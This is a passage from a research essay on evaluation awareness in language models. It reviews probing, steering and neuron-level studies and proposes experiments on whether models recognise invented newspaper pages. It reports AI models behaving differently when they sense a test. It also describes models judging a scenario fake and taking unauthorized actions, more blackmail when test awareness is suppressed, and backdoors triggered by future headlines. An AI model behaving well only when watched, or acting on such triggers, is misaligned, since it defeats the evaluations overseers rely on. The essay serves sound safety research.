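Most of the evidence on the first question is about tests rather than fiction. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had wording such as "You are talking to a real user:" and the other had wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They then used the direction to score new prompts, some from ordinary chatbot conversations and some from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

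The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen benchmark prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In all six models, the best layer scored above 0.7. That is well above chance, but a probe at 0.7 still gets three pairs in ten wrong, and at several layers of the Olmo models the score fell below 0.5.

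Heidari and colleagues found that the probe's scores were only weakly related to what the models wrote. They collected 3,000 answers to MASK prompts from each model and had GPT-5.4 grade, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9 percent of every model's answers got a zero. The rank correlation between probe score and grade stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction reached a higher correlation than the probe.

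The low correlation is less striking than it looks. Every prompt in this comparison came from a benchmark, so there were no ordinary conversations to contrast with the tests. Nearly all the grades were also tied at zero, which keeps the rank correlation far below 1. If a share p of the answers get the same nonzero grade, even a probe that ranks all of them highest reaches a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). That is 0.41 for the model that showed awareness most often (p = 0.061) and 0.07 for the one that showed it least (p = 0.0017). The study is good evidence that a model can represent a prompt as a test without mentioning it, but weaker evidence that the representation is unrelated to what the model mentions.

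The probes also worked in the base versions of two Olmo 3 models, though less well than after the first stage of post-training. That stage changed the direction somewhat. The cosine between the directions before and after it was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Later stages barely changed the direction, with cosines of at least 0.998 between them. Post-training seems to have sharpened a distinction the models had already learned from predicting text. This matters for planted observations because the original proposals mostly concern models that only predict. A base model that separates tests from conversation could plausibly separate invented newspapers from real ones too, but Heidari and colleagues didn't test this.

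#### Probes that read the wording

A probe can score well without detecting recognition. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use. Pairing each announcement with each suggestion gave 36 directions, all built around the same tasks. Noël then checked whether larger models separate tests from ordinary use better, as some earlier work had claimed. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another, though the two pairs differed only in how they suggested ordinary use.

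When Noël rebuilt a direction using the same wording but different tasks, it hardly changed (cosine 0.9995). With different wording, the average cosine was only 0.37, so the wording determined most of what the probe measured. Adding more tasks would barely help with comparisons between models, but averaging over many wordings would help a lot.

The texts used for scoring cause a separate problem. In the set Noël examined, the "test" examples were multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary" examples were requests from real users. These look so different that even a direction built to carry no information about testing achieved a substantial part of the published scores. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark prompts and conversations also differ in topic, style and length. In their favor, the pairs used to build their direction were matched in style, and random directions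 separated the groups less well.

A probe for invented newspaper pages could easily have the same fault. If the researcher's fakes are clean text and the genuine pages are scans full of broken lines, the probe may detect only broken lines. To check, the researcher could type out some genuine pages neatly and add scanning errors to some fakes. If the probe detects recognition, it should still separate the fakes from the genuine pages.

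#### Turning activations into sentences

With another tool, the researcher doesn't have to choose a contrast in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. If the second model succeeds, the description must contain a lot of information about the activation. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description can still be wrong.

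Anthropic used this tool on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). In one simulated conversation, a user grew dependent on the model for emotional support over many months. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the tool described it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model behaved well throughout. In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model thought its environment was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. Most of these transcripts came from a set that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they can't show how common either pattern is. But they suggest that treating a scenario as fake doesn't lead to one particular kind of behavior.

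Such signs are becoming more common in Anthropic's models. In a November post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures from the company's tests. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked an internal sign of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Making that estimate requires changing the activation and seeing what happens, as well as describing it.

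### What happens when researchers change it

Heidari and colleagues also steered four of their models. On the scale from 0 to 3, steering toward "evaluation" raised the average grade for mentioning tests by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. So strong steering along a direction can change what a model writes even when that direction barely correlates with the text. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, gave erratic results and sometimes returned nothing.

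Empty answers are an obvious sign of damage, but milder damage is harder to notice and could worsen a forecast for reasons unrelated to recognition. Researchers therefore also push the model's activations in random directions with the same strength. If a random push worsens the forecasts as much as a push in the "invented" direction does, the result isn't evidence about recognition.

#### Recognizing a test and acting on it

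A direction built by contrasting tests with real use may mix recognizing the situation with choosing what to do in it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* separated the two in a model trained to behave differently under test, using "context probes" for recognition and "behavior probes" for choosing an action. Steering with a context probe made the model act more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned a test. We would expect this if the model can recognize a test and act on it without saying so.

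Hua, Qin and colleagues had earlier trained a model of this kind in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. The model wrote type hints in its code during tests and used emojis with real users. They also trained it to treat any work for Wood Labs, an invented company, as a test. Steering it away from "evaluation" made it behave more as it would with real users, even when the prompt still contained a sign of testing.

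In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua repeated the steering with the model's written reasoning turned off. The use of type hints still increased or decreased depending on which way they steered the model. The model sometimes reasoned anyway, and in their first experiment they had to discard 17 percent of the answers from runs with reasoning turned off. They took the steering direction from the model as it was before the special training, so it can't simply be a control for type hints that the training created.

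Type hints are a good choice because they have nothing to do with harm, so a change in the model's willingness to refuse can't explain the result. But the developers deliberately created the link between tests and type hints, and ordinary models may have no comparable link between judging a page to be fiction and predicting freight rates.

#### Two effects in the same neurons

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, intervened on individual neurons, the small units inside each layer whose outputs add to the activations. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention a test and the other sentences in the same reasoning traces. They then ran the model with each of those neurons held at its average value from the other sentences.

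Holding 5,000 neurons this way cut the share of traces that mentioned a test to at most 1.4 percent. The share had been between 12.6 and 51.8 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding the same number of random neurons had little effect. The models did as well as before on benchmarks of general ability, so broad damage is an unlikely explanation.

The intervention also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. On those questions, holding 30,000 of the selected neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while holding random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 percent. Removing mentions of a test can't have caused this drop, because the responses had none to remove.

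It would be natural to conclude that the model refused less because it had stopped suspecting a test. Feng and colleagues found another cause. Many of the same neurons also push the activations along a direction that produces refusals. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and let r̂ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Feng and colleagues replaced Δ with

Δ − (Δ · r̂) r̂,

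which keeps the whole change except the part along r̂. Mentions of tests stayed rare, but some of the refusals returned. By their estimate, the direct push on refusal accounts for about half of the drop and the missing text for 4 to 10 percent. The remaining 39 to 47 percent is the most that weaker silent recognition could account for, since other internal changes may be part of it.

It is unclear how much, if at all, the intervention weakened silent recognition. Before any reasoning began, it lowered the score of a separate probe for testing by 1.98, but intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.07, more than half as much.

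Steering a model's recognition of fiction could involve a similar confusion. The direction that separates invented pages from genuine ones may also track something like drama or careless writing. Suppressing it might make forecasts about the canal duller and more accurate, even if the model's belief about whether the page was invented never affected them. A researcher could measure a separate direction for drama by contrasting dramatic and dull accounts of real events, then leave that part of the activations unchanged while steering, as Feng and colleagues did for refusal.

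#### Suppressing "fiction" in Claude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) describes steering that comes closer to planted observations. One steering direction contrasted "The following is a fictional scenario." with "The following is a real scenario." Others contrasted tests with ordinary conversations. Anthropic suppressed each direction at the model's middle layer, at a strength of 0.25 times the average length of the activations, because the outputs became strange at higher strengths.

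In simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior, suppressing these directions usually made the model mention tests less and misbehave modestly more. Suppressing random features had similar but weaker effects, so some of the change probably came from disturbing the model at all. Results on more specific tests were mixed:

- In two scenarios about sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime, behavior didn't change.
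- Blackmail became slightly more common with some of the directions, but not with random features.
- In tests of flattery and of going along with deception, several directions made behavior worse. Some made it better, and random features sometimes had effects just as large.

Anthropic concluded that test awareness affected Opus 4.5 less than it had affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing that awareness had moderately increased misbehavior. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar finding of "modest increases" for that later model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

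The contrast between fiction and reality also caused trouble in Kimi K2.5, on which *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four of the strategies from Anthropic's system cards. Only the fiction direction worked, but it changed how harmful the answers were as well as how aware the model seemed of being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem's steering, whose effects on compliance differed from model to model, may have involved a similar mixture. Such a mixture is a serious problem when measuring a refusal rate. It matters less for a question about container ships, though "fiction" could still be mixed with other things that affect the forecast.

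### Following the premise inside the model

The third question is the hardest to study, because a model can repeat a premise without inferring anything from it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave small models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Some heads pushed the answer toward the city the model had memorized, and others toward the city in the prompt. By changing the strength of a single head, the researchers could make the model give the false answer 88 percent of the time.

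So the stored fact and the premise can compete inside a model, and a researcher can change which one determines the output. But a head can copy "London" from the prompt without the model having inferred that ambassadors to Poland would now live in London. Similarly, evidence that a model represents the words "canal destroyed" doesn't show that it has inferred the consequences. To test that, the researcher needs to look for something the page never mentions, such as the Suez route.

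A researcher can train a probe on ordinary shipping stories to identify a ship's route, then apply it while the model reads an unrelated sentence about a ship leaving Shanghai for New York. If the model has followed the premise, the probe should indicate "Suez" or "rail to the coast" before the model has written either. To test whether the model uses this information, the researcher can run it again on a page where the canal is open, copy the activations that encode the route, and insert them into the first run. If the predicted journey time falls to match the canal route, the model was using the route to predict the time. If the time doesn't change, the probe may have found a by-product that the model doesn't use for this prediction.

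Truth probes are meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. They are less useful here because a faithful model should represent "the canal is gone" as false in our world while still reasoning from it.

A probe for time might detect some kinds of leakage. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained probes that separated past events from events after a model's training data with about 90 percent accuracy. They also trained models to show a hidden behavior only when they saw headlines from after the training data ended, and found that steering along a direction for the date changed how often the behavior appeared. If a model is told to answer as though it were 2018, a similar probe could check whether it represents the 2020 pandemic as a future event or still as a past one that it leaves out of its answers. Even if the probe showed the pandemic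 as a future event, the model's forecast could still contain leakage, because knowledge of the pandemic may already have changed how the model weighs other facts, much as hindsight did for Fischhoff's students.

### Steering recognition while scoring predictions

None of these studies steered recognition while scoring predictions inside a false premise. The closest is a small test in the Opus 4.5 system card. Anthropic suppressed the directions for test awareness, and separately a direction for refusal, while the model answered multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Its scores didn't change significantly, which is some evidence that steering of this strength leaves knowledge intact. But the questions were about the real world, so the model had no false premise to follow.

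A better experiment could add steering to the behavioral test described earlier, in which true reports of recent events look genuine in some versions and invented in others. The steering would go as follows:

1. Build the "invented" direction from many pairs of texts, with several different ways of saying that a text is invented and several of saying that it is genuine. Keep the topics separate from those in the forecasts.
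2. Check that suppressing the direction makes the model more willing to call a suspicious page genuine, and that the probe isn't just reading layout.
3. Steer only while the model reads the page, so that the push doesn't act directly on the style of what it writes afterward. Try several strengths, in both directions.
4. Repeat this with 20 random directions of the same length.
5. Steer the model in the same ways while it answers forecasting questions with no planted page, to measure general damage.

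Suppose the average Brier score on the invented-looking pages is 0.20 without steering and 0.16 with recognition suppressed. If the random directions give scores between 0.19 and 0.22, and the ordinary forecasts don't change, recognition was probably making the predictions worse. If the score stays at 0.20 even though the model now labels the pages genuine, recognition probably wasn't the problem. With 20 random directions, a direction that had nothing to do with recognition would give the lowest score about once in 21 experiments, so a drop like the one to 0.16 would need repeating in other models.

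For a premise that clearly contradicts what the model has learned, the researcher could return to Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and its modern twin. Both would read the invented page from March 1931, and the researcher would suppress the "invented" direction in the twin. If the twin's answers about 1935 move closer to Talkie's, recognizing the page as fiction was probably part of the reason the two models answered differently. If they move toward the real 1935, the twin may have needed to recognize the page as fiction to set aside what it had learned about that year.
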